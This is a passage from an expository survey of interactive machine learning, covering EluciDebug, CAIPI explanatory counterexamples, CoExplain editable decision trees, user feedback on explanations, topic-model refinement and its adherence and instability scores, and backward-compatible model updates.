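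When a user selects a message, EluciDebug shows the words that influenced the prediction, with stronger evidence in larger type, and a chart of how many messages each folder holds. Another panel lists every word the program uses, with a bar for each folder. Dragging a bar upwards raises *p*, as in the "reservation" example, and users can also add or remove words. *F* grows as the user labels more messages, so the program rescales *p* to preserve the ratio between them; otherwise *p* would matter less and less. After each change, arrows show where the program's confidence has risen or fallen, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has changed. A display like this would let the email user see how reweighting "reservation" had affected the hotel's sales message.

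To evaluate EluciDebug, Kulesza and colleagues asked 77 people with little or no programming experience to make its predictions as accurate as possible in 30 minutes. The program began with five labelled messages about hockey, five about baseball and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations in which they could only label messages. The table gives averages. F1 measures accuracy by combining missed messages and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

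| | Labels only | Full EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 of the classifier people worked with | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 after retraining on every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the program (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

People with the full program produced better classifiers than the labels-only group, using about a quarter as many labels. On average, they also added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted the importance of 18.3. Each of their actions improved F1 about twice as much as an action in the labels-only group. They understood which words mattered, including ones that weren't obvious, but averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about the effect of folder size, even though the program displayed it.

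The third row of the table, which seems to favour labelling, comes from an analysis that Kulesza and colleagues ran afterwards using only people's labels. It left out all the work that users of the full program had done on words. The analysis shows that many labels and a large vocabulary can make a very good classifier if labelling is quick. When they compared people after equal numbers of actions, the labels-only group never did better than the group with the full program.

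The full program both showed explanations and let users change words, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Better understanding did correlate with better classifiers, but only modestly (0.28).

### Correcting an explanation

EluciDebug can show users its actual weights because it uses naive Bayes, which is a simple model. An image-classifying neural network has no short list of words to adjust, and it may be right for the wrong reasons, for example by recognising a disease from something in the background of a scan. Confirming that the label is right does not stop the network from using the wrong evidence.

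Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, proposed an algorithm called CAIPI that lets users correct the reason as well as the label. It repeats the following steps:

1. The program picks an unlabelled example to ask about, as in active learning, and predicts a label.
2. It shows the user the example, the prediction and an explanation that highlights the parts that influenced the prediction most.
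3. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the highlighted parts that are irrelevant. If both are right, the user changes nothing.
4. For each part the user marked, the program makes several copies of the example with the same label but with that part altered, for instance by filling it with random values.
5. The program adds the example and the copies to its training data and retrains. It stops when it has used up its budget of questions or the model is good enough.

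The altered copies are called counterexamples. If a user marks a grey patch in the corner of a picture of a shirt, the program creates more pictures of the shirt with different patches, all labelled "shirt". The patch no longer helps to predict the label, so the model is less likely to rely on it. A linear classifier scores an example by multiplying its features by a set of weights **w** and adding the results. If two copies **a** and **b** receive the same score, then **w** · (**a** − **b**) = 0. The copies differ only in the patch, so the classifier gives that difference no weight.

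The explanations in step 2 come from LIME, a method that alters the example in many ways, records how the model's predictions change, and fits a simple model to the results. In CAIPI, this simple model is a weighted sum that can give nonzero weight to only a few parts of the example. LIME can produce different explanations of the same prediction because it picks the alterations at random, so Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the parts it identified most often. Without a precaution like this, a user might correct a reason the model never used.

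Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on a collection of 70,000 pictures of clothing and other fashion products, adding a small patch to a corner of each. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch depended on the type of product, but in the test pictures it was random.

| Counterexamples per training picture | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
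| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| 1 | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| 3 | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 85.8% |

Without corrections, the network relied heavily on the patches. One counterexample per picture removed most of this reliance, and five worked about as well as an earlier method that constrains the network directly (85.3 percent). However, Teso and Kersting simulated the user, who marked the patch correctly in every training picture. No real person would correct tens of thousands of pictures, so the experiment shows only what perfect corrections can do.

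Another simulation showed that the effect of even a perfect correction depends on the type of model. Teso and Kersting made a set of small coloured images that two different rules classified equally well, so labels alone could not show which rule the user had in mind. Corrected explanations clearly moved one linear classifier towards the chosen rule but had little effect on another, which was poorly suited to rules that involve only a few features.

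The only people in the evaluation were 17 students, who watched a program learn but did not correct it. Without explanations, 35 percent believed it had learned the right rule. With explanations, 65 percent believed this when the explanations came to match the rule and 12 percent when they didn't, although the predictions were the same each time. The explanations therefore helped students notice when the program predicted correctly but had learned the wrong rule.

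CAIPI's users can mark parts that should not matter, but they cannot point out something the model has overlooked. Comparisons are also difficult to express. In an example from *Talking Back* (2025), a program asks whether a user meant to put two similar items in different classes, and the user replies that some property is much larger in one of them. The program could store this as a separate explanation for each item, but it would then lose the information that the items are otherwise alike. An email user might have the same problem when explaining that a hotel's booking confirmation differs from its sales message only in having a booking number.

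Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, examined how well people correct explanations. They were following up earlier research in which people who first saw a system do well later relied on it too much. Across two experiments, 713 people looked at blurred photographs in which a box supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, the box was right in 60 percent of the 40 pictures each person saw, but the mistakes came mostly early for some people, mostly late for others and evenly throughout for the rest.

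The corrections were generally satisfactory, and the order of the mistakes had only small and inconsistent effects on their quality. This is encouraging, but most people can locate a face, while correcting an explanation of a medical scan would take more expertise and perhaps more than six seconds. The classifier was also fictitious, so the experiments could not test whether the corrections would have improved a model.

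Users also have to find a mistake before they can correct it, which can be hard when an explanation has many steps. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people identified the wrong step in a language model's reasoning 85.2 percent of the time with an interactive graph, compared with 66.1 percent with ordinary text.

### Editing the rules

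The most direct way to correct a model is to change its rules. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) developed CoExplain, a program that lets users do this. It builds a decision tree that imitates an existing neural network. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether a house has more than three bedrooms, that leads to a prediction. The user can rewrite the tree, and CoExplain converts the new version into an equivalent neural network that it can train further. On request, it adjusts the numbers in the user's rules or reorganises the tree, within limits meant to keep the result close to what the user wrote.

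Kulesza and colleagues warned that explaining a neural network as a decision tree is less sound, because the tree is a different model. CoExplain partly avoids this problem. Its first tree only imitates the network, but once the user edits the tree, the program builds the network from it.

Before building CoExplain, Chen and colleagues watched 14 university students write rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. Most preferred their own rules to more accurate ones the researchers supplied. One said that the more she focused on accuracy, "the less I used logic". But the students often had trouble choosing numbers. A student might know that blood pressure matters for heart disease but not what a normal reading is. Because a rule requires a precise threshold, it is a poor way to express approximate knowledge.

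In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues compared CoExplain with read-only explanations and with an editor that gave no help. The 43 participants understood the model better when they could edit it, with or without help, than when they could only read explanations, and the edited models also matched their knowledge more closely. They needed less time and fewer edits with CoExplain than with the unassisted editor. However, matching a user's knowledge more closely can make the model worse if the user is mistaken.

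### Explanations that users cannot answer

Many systems offer explanations but no way to respond to them. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments, each with 180 participants, on how people react to this. Participants imagined that they had to sort their boss's email and were deciding whether to use a program that labelled messages "hockey" or "baseball". Each reviewed 20 messages with the program's predictions.

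The researchers varied whether participants saw an explanation and what feedback they could give, which produced six groups. Half of the participants saw an explanation that highlighted the three words with the most influence on the prediction. Separately, a third could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected each label, and a third named three important words for each message and the category they indicated. The researchers told those who gave feedback that the program would use it after the twentieth message. It never did, so the results reflect people's reactions to being asked for feedback rather than to seeing its effect.

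The first experiment used a naive Bayes classifier trained on only 16 messages, which was 76.5 percent accurate. Smith-Renner and colleagues analysed the answers of 178 people. Those who saw explanations were significantly more frustrated than those who did not, and trusted the classifier less. People who could give either kind of feedback were less frustrated and trusted it more.

Explanations without feedback were therefore the worst combination, but only because the two effects added up. The interaction between them was not significant, so there was no evidence that explanations became more frustrating when people could not give feedback. People's comments suggest that the main problem was the model's quality. Of those who saw explanations, 81 percent said the model was not good enough, compared with 26 percent of those who did not see them. The explanations probably made the weak model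 look especially bad, because they sometimes highlighted words that pointed to the other category.

Smith-Renner and colleagues also showed people a message that the program had misclassified earlier and asked how the program would label it now. The table gives the share of each group who expected the right answer.

| | No feedback | Corrected labels | Named words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63% | 80% | 90% |
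| Explanation | 43% | 86% | 73% |

People who have spent time on corrections can reasonably expect improvement, but 53 percent of the people who had given no feedback also thought the program would now get the message right. When asked about their expectations, only 13 percent of them pointed out that it had received nothing to learn from. Some believed that such programs improve just by running. Smith-Renner and colleagues had predicted that explanations would encourage this belief by making the program seem able to reflect on its mistakes, but they found no such effect.

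The second experiment repeated the first with a classifier trained on 200 messages, which was 94.4 percent accurate. People were less frustrated overall than in the first experiment (2.64 on a seven-point scale, down from 3.90), and neither seeing explanations nor giving feedback significantly affected their frustration. This time, explanations and feedback did interact in their effect on trust. People who had to name important words without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less than those who neither saw explanations nor gave feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback without knowing why the classifier needs it. Of those who saw explanations, 80 percent called the classifier good enough, compared with 65 percent of the rest.

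In both experiments, people strongly agreed that being able to give feedback was important, with averages of 6.4 and 6.3 out of 7. Participants who named words expected more improvement than those who gave no feedback, but participants who corrected labels did not. Some felt that correcting labels was not enough, and one wrote that "simply telling it that it was wrong may make it less accurate".

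Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied the feedback to see what effect it would have had. For each word a participant had named, they raised the weight by 20 percent for the chosen category and lowered it by 20 percent for the other.

| | Before feedback | After label feedback | After word feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Stronger model | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

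The gains differed by less than 0.2 percentage points between people who had seen explanations and those who had not. This makes it less certain that EluciDebug's explanations improved its users' classifiers, since much of the improvement may have come from the ability to change words. The comparison is not exact, because EluciDebug gave fuller explanations and updated them after each correction, whereas these participants saw three highlighted words and never saw their feedback take effect.

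### Showing what a correction will do

Schnabel and colleagues studied when and how a system should show the effect of feedback. They built a news site with a list of four recommendations beside the articles. When a reader liked an article, the program looked for others with similar text and updated the list. Participants had five minutes to choose articles to read on a flight.

The researchers varied when the list updated. In one version, readers saw a preview of the new list when they moved the pointer over the "like" button, before clicking. In others, the list changed right after a click, after every third like, or never. In versions where the list changed, the site either highlighted the differences or just replaced the old list.

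Eleven employees of a technology company tried several versions in a laboratory, and eight preferred the preview. They liked seeing the effect of a like before committing to it, and some worried that a careless click would spoil their recommendations. People who preferred other versions found the preview's constant changes distracting or hard to keep track of. Nine of the 11 preferred highlighted changes, although some disliked seeing articles greyed out before they disappeared.

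In an online experiment with 567 usable responses, people who held the pointer over the "like" button for more than a second were significantly less likely to click if they saw a preview of their next list of recommendations than if the list updated immediately or after a delay. They were using the preview to decide which feedback to give, but it showed only the next list, so they could not see how a like might affect their recommendations weeks later.

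People whose list changed only after every third like clicked the button most. The two delayed versions averaged 7.5 and 8.5 likes per person, compared with about 4.8 for immediate updates. Nine of the 11 laboratory participants named the delay as their least favourite version, and several said they had kept clicking to make the list change. A company that counted likes might wrongly conclude that readers preferred the delay, and a recommender trained on those clicks would count them as interest in the articles even when people clicked out of impatience.

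## How a correction enters the model and how adherence is scored

A user who asks a topic model to add a word to a topic can check whether the word then appears in the topic's list. Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2019), in *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?*, called user control "a key user interface design principle" for such systems and proposed a way to score it. Coherence and similar measures show how well topics fit a collection of text, but a model can have coherent topics and still fail to make the changes its user requests. Earlier evaluations had mostly tested one system alone, compared an interactive system with one that took no feedback, or covered only a few kinds of request. Kumar and colleagues built three systems that accept the same seven refinements and compared them using simulated users.

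### Forgetting and relearning

All three systems use latent Dirichlet allocation, the algorithm that produced the airline topics. Two of them use Gibbs sampling, the method of redrawing one word's topic at a time that Renner used. For an occurrence of word *w* in document *d*, the probability of choosing topic *t* is proportional to

(*n*(d,t) + α) × (*n*(w,t) + β) ÷ (*n*(t) + *V*β)

Here *n*(d,t) is the number of words in the document currently in the topic, *n*(w,t) is the number of times the word occurs in the topic across the whole collection, *n*(t) is the total number of words in the topic, and *V* is the vocabulary size. The counts leave out the occurrence whose topic the program is redrawing. The small priors α and β act like imaginary occurrences, as the smoothing term did in EluciDebug. Renner, who also publishes as Smith-Renner, set α to 0.1 and β to 0.01.

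Suppose the airline model has a baggage topic with 950 words, of which 200 are "bag" and two are "carousel". Another ten occurrences of "carousel" are in a topic about waiting at the gate, which has 1,950 words. The vocabulary has 5,000 words. (These counts are made up.) A user who wants "carousel" in the baggage topic types it into that topic's list, and the program responds in three steps:

1. **Forget.** The program finds the ten occurrences of "carousel" outside the baggage topic, sets their topic to −1, which is not a valid topic, and subtracts them from the counts.
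2. **Add the new information.** It changes either the word's prior or the rule for choosing a topic.
3. **Resample.** It passes over the collection again, up to 20 times in Kumar and colleagues' simulation.

The systems differ mainly in step 2. One method is to raise the word's prior in the chosen topic by the gap between its count and that of the topic's most frequent word:

new β(w,t) = β + *n*(top word,t) − *n*(w,t)

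For "carousel", this gives 0.01 + 200 − 2, or 198.01. The prior now differs from word to word, so the sum of all the priors replaces *V*β in the sampling formula.

The other method, a constraint, comes from *Efficient Methods for Incorporating Knowledge into Topic Models* (Yang, Downey and Boyd-Graber, 2015). It multiplies the sampling formula by exp(*f*), where *f* is a score for how well a topic agrees with what the user has said. When a user adds a word, *f* is 0 for the chosen topic and log(10⁻⁸) for every other topic. This leaves the chosen topic's value unchanged and divides the others by 100 million. Kumar and colleagues call this a soft constraint because the other topics remain possible. Setting *f* to minus infinity would rule them out.

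The table shows what happens to one of the ten occurrences, in a tweet where three other words are assigned to the gate topic and one to the baggage topic. It omits the model's other topics.

| | Value for gate | Value for baggage | Probability of baggage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 0.0140 | 0.0022 | 14% |
| After forgetting only | 0.000016 | 0.0022 | 99.3% |
| After forgetting and raising the prior | 0.000016 | 0.18 | 99.99% |
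| After forgetting and adding the constraint | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0022 | almost 100% |

Forgetting accounts for most of the effect here, because the gate topic no longer has any occurrences of "carousel" that would make another more likely to be assigned to it. Either method then makes the move nearly certain.

The methods have different effects on the word list, which ranks words by their share of the topic. Even if all 12 occurrences of "carousel" end up in the baggage topic, the constraint leaves it with a count of 12, far behind "bag" with 200. The raised prior adds 198 imaginary occurrences to the 12 real ones, which puts "carousel" first with 210.

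Kumar and colleagues show the same effect in a ten-topic model. One topic has "court", "law" and "justice" among its top words, and a user wants to add "injustice", which starts at rank 1,035. The constraint raises it only to rank 631, because the word is too rare to rank higher even if all its occurrences are counted. The prior raises it to rank 1.

Renner's dissertation lists rare words as a limitation of priors because the data can override the priors. This seems unlikely to be a problem when a user adds a word, since the update always closes the gap between that word and the most frequent word in the topic.

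The third system also changes priors but replaces Gibbs sampling with variational inference. This method keeps an estimated count, possibly fractional, for every combination of word and topic, rather than placing each occurrence of a word in one topic. It alternates between using these counts to estimate which topics the words belong to and using those estimates to update the counts. To forget a word in a topic, the system resets the word's count there to the default prior.

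### The other refinements

The remaining refinements use the same techniques. To split or create a topic, the user first picks seed words that show what the new topic should be about.

| Refinement | With priors | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Remove word | Lower its prior in the topic to 10⁻⁸ | Multiply the topic's value for that word by 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove document | Lower the document's prior for the topic to 10⁻⁸ | Multiply the topic's value for every word in the document by 10⁻⁸ |
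| Change word order | Raise the lower word's prior by the gap between the two counts | Multiply other topics' values for the lower word by a factor that depends on the gap |
| Create topic | Give each seed word a prior of 100 in the new topic | Multiply other topics' values for the seed words by 10⁻⁸ |
| Split topic | Move part of the old topic to a new one, then treat the seed words as above | The same, with the constraint for seed words |
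| Merge topics | Move everything in one topic to the other | The same |

The word-order constraint appears to contain a mistake. Suppose a user wants to move a word above another that occurs 20 more times in the topic, and the lower word has 80 occurrences in other topics. Moving a quarter of those into the topic would close the gap, so the paper's ratio *r* is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. When *r* is at most 1, the paper sets *f* to 1 − *r* for the other topics, which is 0.75 here. But exp(0.75) is about 2.1, so this roughly doubles the other topics' values and draws the word away from the topic where the user wants more of it.

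*A User-Centered, Interactive, Human-in-the-Loop Topic Modelling System* (Fang, Alqazlan and colleagues, 2023) adapts the same rule but multiplies by 1 − *r* directly, which lowers the other topics' values to 75 percent of what they were. Kumar and colleagues may have left a logarithm out of the printed formula. If their program had the same error, it would help explain why constraints did so badly on word order.

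### Turning a request into a score

Kumar and colleagues call their measure "control". For a request about a single word, it is the actual change in rank divided by the expected change:

adherence = (old rank − new rank) ÷ (old rank − requested rank)

A score of 1 means the word went exactly where the user wanted, and 0 means it did not move. Removing a document works like removing a word, except that the ranks come from the topic's list of documents.

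Dragging a word to a new position specifies the requested rank, but adding a word doesn't, and the paper does not say what rank it assumes in that case. Rank 1 is a reasonable guess, because the update for priors is meant to match the topic's top word. The user may also only want the word to make the visible list, which might mean reaching rank 20. The table shows the scores for "injustice" under both assumptions, and for a made-up word that moves from rank 25 to rank 10.

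| Change in rank | Adherence if the target is rank 1 | Adherence if the target is rank 20 |
|---|---|---|
| "Injustice" with constraints: 1,035 to 631 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| "Injustice" with priors: 1,035 to 1 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Made-up word: 25 to 10 | 0.63 | 3.00 |

The assumption matters a great deal for a word that starts near the top of the list and hardly at all for one that starts far down.

A score of 0.39 also seems too high for "injustice" with constraints, since a user who can see only 20 words would notice no change. If the word had stopped at rank 25, it would have scored 0.98 and the user still would not have seen it. Reporting how often an added word reaches the visible list, along with the score, would be useful.

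Requests about whole topics have no single rank to compare, so Kumar and colleagues count words instead:

- **Create:** seed words that appear in the new topic ÷ all seed words
- **Merge:** words in the merged topic that came from either original topic ÷ all words shown
- **Split:** (score of the old topic + score of the new topic) ÷ 2, with each scored as if the user had just created it

For example, a new topic that includes three of its four seed words scores 0.75. If a user splits a topic and the new part contains all five of the words meant for it, while the old part keeps nine of its 15, the score is the average of 1 and 0.6, or 0.8.

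These formulas miss some obvious failures. If a user merges baggage with delays and all 20 words in the resulting list come from delays, the merge still scores a perfect 1. A created topic that contains its seed words can also score 1, even if every other word in its list is nonsense. Counting the words from each original topic separately would fix the merge score. The score for created topics is harder to fix because the user has not said what else belongs in the topic.

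### The simulation

Kumar and colleagues tested the three systems on 7,000 articles from the *Guardian*, 500 from each of 14 categories such as business, football and law. They trained 40 starting models, half with ten topics and half with twenty. They wrote two programs to simulate users.

The "random user" chose topics, words and documents at random. The "good user" had access to each article's category and tried to make mixed topics purer. To add words, for example, it looked for a topic whose top 20 documents came from several categories and added one to five words typical of the most common one. To create a topic, it picked a category that no existing topic represented well and supplied ten typical words as seeds. Each simulated user made each of the seven requests 100 times in each system, for a total of 4,200 runs.

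The table gives average adherence, with the good user's score first and the random user's second.

| Refinement | Constraints | Priors with Gibbs sampling | Priors with variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove word | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Remove document | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 0.72 |
| Merge topics | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Add word | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
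| Create topic | 0.81 / 0.08 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Split topic | 0.79 / 0.91 | 0.87 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 1.00 |
| Change word order | 0.19 / 0.41 | 0.56 / 1.19 | 0.44 / 1.02 |

All three systems removed words almost perfectly. Keeping a word out of a topic requires no evidence from the text, so a constraint can do it as well as a prior can. Constraints did worse at adding words and creating topics, which depend on how often the words occur. None of the systems could reliably put words in the order the good user wanted. Kumar and colleagues say this is because the model is probabilistic, since a word's rank depends on counts that change with every pass.

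When the simulated users created topics with constraints, adherence was 0.81 for the good user and only 0.08 for the random user, the largest difference between them. Words typical of one category can form a topic because they tend to occur in the same articles, unlike randomly chosen words. A constraint can only move occurrences that already exist, and other words in those articles may also end up in the new topic, where the more common ones rank above the seed words. A prior of 100 adds 100 imaginary occurrences of each seed word whether or not the articles support the grouping, so adherence in the systems with priors was almost the same for both users. The adherence score counts requests the same way whether or not the data support them, so it does not show whether a model should follow a request that its data contradict.

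The simulated users avoided the expense of recruiting real ones, and Crisan and Correll later also used simulation to study topic models in *User Ex Machina* (2021). But in *Digging into User Control* (2020), Smith-Renner, Kumar and colleagues called the earlier simulations "prima facie implausible" because they ignored real people's variety, insight and reactions to imperfect updates. The researchers compared the same three approaches using requests from 95 people organising airline complaints.

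The main result held, but constraints scored lower than they had with the good user: 0.62 for adding words, 0.53 for creating topics and 0.06 for changing word order. Priors with Gibbs sampling still scored 0.99 for adding words and 1 for creating topics. The texts were tweets instead of news articles, so the people's requests may not explain the whole drop.

### Adherence and coherence

Kumar and colleagues conclude that priors give users more control but constraints produce better topics. They measured topic quality as the change in coherence after each of the good user's requests, using Wikipedia as the reference text. The table lists these changes in units of 0.0001.

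| Refinement | Constraints | Priors with Gibbs sampling | Priors with variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove word | +5.4 | +3.0 | +1.2 |
| Remove document | −1.7 | +0.8 | −6.0 |
| Merge topics | +6.3 | −0.4 | +1.4 |
| Add word | +3.0 | +3.1 | +1.7 |
| Create topic | −6.6 | −11.0 | −13.0 |
| Split topic | +1.9 | −7.9 | −1.6 |
| Change word order | +1.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Constraints did best for five of the seven refinements. The systems did not differ significantly when the user added a word, and priors with Gibbs sampling did best when the user removed a document.

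A trade-off between adherence and coherence is plausible because a prior can force "injustice" to the top of a topic's word list even if the word doesn't often occur alongside the topic's other words. Some of the trade-off may also come from the measure itself. Coherence scores are higher for words that appear together in Wikipedia, so a model that carries out an unusual request will tend to score lower.

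The differences are tiny, however. The largest gain, from merging topics with constraints, was 0.00063, whereas the coherence of Renner's airline topics ranged from 0.009 to 0.045. For 19 of the 21 averages in the table, the standard deviation was larger than the average, so the same refinement often raised coherence in one run and lowered it in another. With 100 runs per combination, even small differences can be statistically significant.

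The trade-off also did not appear when real people made the requests. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiment, priors with Gibbs sampling had the highest average adherence (0.84) and the highest final coherence (0.0074). Constraints had lower adherence (0.70) and similar coherence (0.0070), while priors with variational inference had high adherence (0.82) but the lowest coherence (0.0057). The choice between Gibbs sampling and variational inference seems to have affected coherence more than the choice between priors and constraints did. Nobody tested constraints with variational inference, which would have helped to separate the effects of the two choices.

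The simulation is good evidence that priors and constraints respond differently to rare or unrelated words, but the evidence that designers must give up good topics to get control is much weaker.

### Problems with the score

Kumar and colleagues define the actual change in rank as an absolute difference, which can't be negative, but they also write that a negative score means the model did the opposite of what the user wanted. Smith-Renner and colleagues give an example in which a user moves a word up two positions and it goes down one instead. They score this as −0.5, which requires counting the direction of the change. With absolute differences, the same failure would score +0.5, as if the model had done half of what the user asked. The formula given earlier in this section therefore keeps the sign.

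Scores above 1 can also offset scores below 1 in an average. Suppose two users each want to move a word from rank 8 to rank 6. One word moves to rank 4, for a score of 2, and the other doesn't move, for a score of 0. The average is a perfect 1, although neither user got what they asked for.

In the results on word order, priors with variational inference averaged 1.02 for the random user, which looks almost ideal, but the standard deviation was 0.27, so many of the words must have missed their targets. Averaging each score's distance from 1 would reveal these misses. In the example with two users, both distances are 1, so the average error is also 1.

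Overshooting is not always an error, though. Kumar and colleagues describe the request as putting one word higher than another, and a word that lands two places higher than necessary still satisfies that request. Calling it an overshoot assumes that the user cared about the exact position.

The "expected" change is thus the designer's guess at what the user meant. Before this research, Renner had asked the 12 people who refined the airline topics about their strategies. Two of them dragged three descriptive words to the front of a list because the interface named each topic after its first three words. Any order of those three words would presumably have satisfied them. Another person added words only to see whether they occurred in the topic's documents, and undid the change if they didn't. That person could be disappointed even when an added word reached the top of the list and scored 1.

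Combining scores for different refinements is also risky. Kumar and colleagues warn that these scores are not comparable and test each refinement separately. Smith-Renner and colleagues nevertheless average the scores for all of a person's refinements, including deleting a topic and banning a word from the whole model, both of which always score 1.

An average like this depends heavily on which changes people make. With constraints, removing a word scored 0.97 and changing word order scored 0.06. On the same system, someone who removed eight words and reordered two would average 0.79, while someone who removed two and reordered eight would average 0.24. If people stop using controls that don't work, the average will rise even though the system hasn't improved.

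### Later systems

Smith-Renner and colleagues renamed the measure "adherence" and kept its formulas. Other researchers have built on the algorithms without adopting the score. Fang and colleagues make the constraints hard, so a word that a user adds to one topic cannot belong to any other. Their program also suggests words that are common in the topic's documents and close to it in meaning, so users are less likely to ask for something the text does not support. In a study with 20 people, 56 of the 115 words that participants added with the new program were suggestions.

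Fang and colleagues examined whether people ended up with a useful model, rather than scoring individual requests. A researcher used the program to sort 2,607 patents into categories that Ribeiro and Shapira had identified in an earlier study. She judged that 30 percent of the ten highest-ranked documents in each topic were in the right category before she refined the model, and 96 percent afterwards. This measure is closer to what the researcher wanted than any change in rank, but it cannot show which requests the program carried out, since a model could reach 96 percent even if the program failed to carry out half of them.

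Gao, Norkute and Agrawal (2024), in *Evaluating Interactive Topic Models in Applied Settings*, chose to give users less control. When a user promotes a word in a topic, their program temporarily sets the word's count to that of the topic's most frequent word and redraws the topic of each of the word's occurrences in other topics. The final word list uses only real occurrences, so "carousel" could gain at most its ten occurrences from the gate topic and would still rank far below "bag". They also replaced "add" and "remove" with "promote" and "demote", which are more accurate because every word in the model belongs to every topic to some degree. The new names can bring users' expectations closer to what the program will do, though they don't make it follow corrections more closely.

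Two analysts at Thomson Reuters each used this program to refine a model of about 10,000 employee survey responses. Both raised its coherence, even when Gao and colleagues used about 2,000 later responses as the reference text. Two colleagues then read some of the later responses and chose the topic that fitted each one best. One refined model agreed with their choices better than the original did (−1.2 against −3.5) and the other agreed less (−8.1), on a scale where 0 is full agreement.

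The model that scored −8.1 had done best on another test, in which the judges had to spot the word that did not belong in a topic's list. Gao and colleagues conclude that its refinements had fitted the old responses too closely. This is only a case study, with two refiners, two judges and ten questions per test for each model, but it suggests that a model can respond faithfully to each request and produce convincing word lists, yet still work poorly on new text.

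## Unrequested changes, waiting time and undo

Adherence covers only the change a user asked for. A topic model that puts "carousel" at the top of the baggage topic scores 1 for that request, even if the cancellations topic loses half its words in the same update. Users also need to know what else has changed, how long they will wait, and whether they can undo the update.

### How one correction changes other outputs

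Corrections have side effects because a model uses the same numbers to produce many outputs. In the earlier tweet, "carousel", "waiting" and two other words belong to the gate topic, and a fifth word belongs to baggage. Of the four words around "waiting", three are in gate and one is in baggage. When the user's request moves "carousel" to baggage, each topic has two of the four. With α at 0.1, this raises the odds that "waiting" will join baggage instead of gate by a factor of about 2.8. If it does, baggage gains an occurrence of "waiting", which makes the same move slightly more likely in other tweets.

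In supervised learning, one training example can similarly affect predictions about others. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use a measure of this called cross-influence, which Kulynych and others had defined earlier:

cross-influence of *i* on *j* = Pr(correct on *j*, trained with *i*) − Pr(correct on *j*, trained without *i*)

These are probabilities because training involves chance, so repeated runs on the same data can give different models. Suppose an email sorter files the cruise brochure correctly in 90 of 100 runs without the user's correction to the hotel message, but in only 60 with it. The correction then has a cross-influence of −0.3 on the brochure. It may also have a cross-influence of +0.3 on an airline's confirmation, which is what the user wanted. A correction with no cross-influence would fix only the corrected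 message, so designers cannot aim to eliminate side effects altogether.

### Measuring instability

Renner measures side effects in a topic model by comparing the 20 highest-ranked words in each topic before and after an update, leaving out any topic the user refined. For each of the others,

change = 1 − (number of words in both lists ÷ 20)

Instability is the average of these values. If an update replaces two of a topic's 20 words, the change for that topic is 1 − 18/20, or 0.10. The table shows made-up cases in which a user refines one of ten topics.

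| What happens to the other nine topics | Instability |
|---|---|
| Each loses two of its 20 words | 0.10 |
| One loses 18 words and the rest lose none | 0.10 |
| One loses two words and the rest lose none | 0.01 |
| Every list keeps its words but reverses their order | 0 |

The first two cases get the same score, although a user would probably mind the second much more. Reporting the largest change along with the average would distinguish them. The last case scores 0 because the measure ignores order. In Renner's first study, reversing the lists would have renamed every topic, since each topic was named after its top three words. The measure also misses unrequested changes inside the refined topic, such as "luggage" dropping out when the user adds "carousel".

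Some of the measured instability may not come from the request. Gibbs sampling redraws topics at random, so a few words would probably change even if the program ran the same number of passes without a request. In Renner's later comparison of three systems, average instability was 0.12 for both systems that used Gibbs sampling and 0.03 for the one that used variational inference. A run without a request would show how much of the 0.12 was due to chance.

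### Updates that break what users have learned

Instability treats every change alike because a topic model has no correct answers. With a classifier, it is possible to separate new mistakes from improvements. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a compatibility score for this purpose:

compatibility = examples both versions get right ÷ examples the old version got right

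A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new mistakes. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. The program is 95 percent accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes mistakes about elderly patients. The table adds made-up numbers to this example.

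| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for 800 younger patients | 750 | 800 |
| Correct for 200 elderly patients | 200 | 180 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 98% |

Both versions are right about 930 patients, so the score is 930 ÷ 950, or 0.98. This high score offers little reassurance, because it is the lowest possible for an update from 95 to 98 percent accuracy on these 1,000 patients. The new version makes only 20 mistakes in total. For the elderly patients, the score is 0.90, which matters more to the doctor because she has stopped checking those predictions. Bansal and colleagues make a similar distinction by calling an update "locally compatible" if it preserves every correct answer in the cases where a particular user trusts the system.

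They also tested whether incompatible updates do harm. People recruited online judged whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from a program that was right 80 percent of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. People could also have the answer computed for them, which earned and cost nothing. To make money, participants had to learn where the program made mistakes, for example on blue squares.

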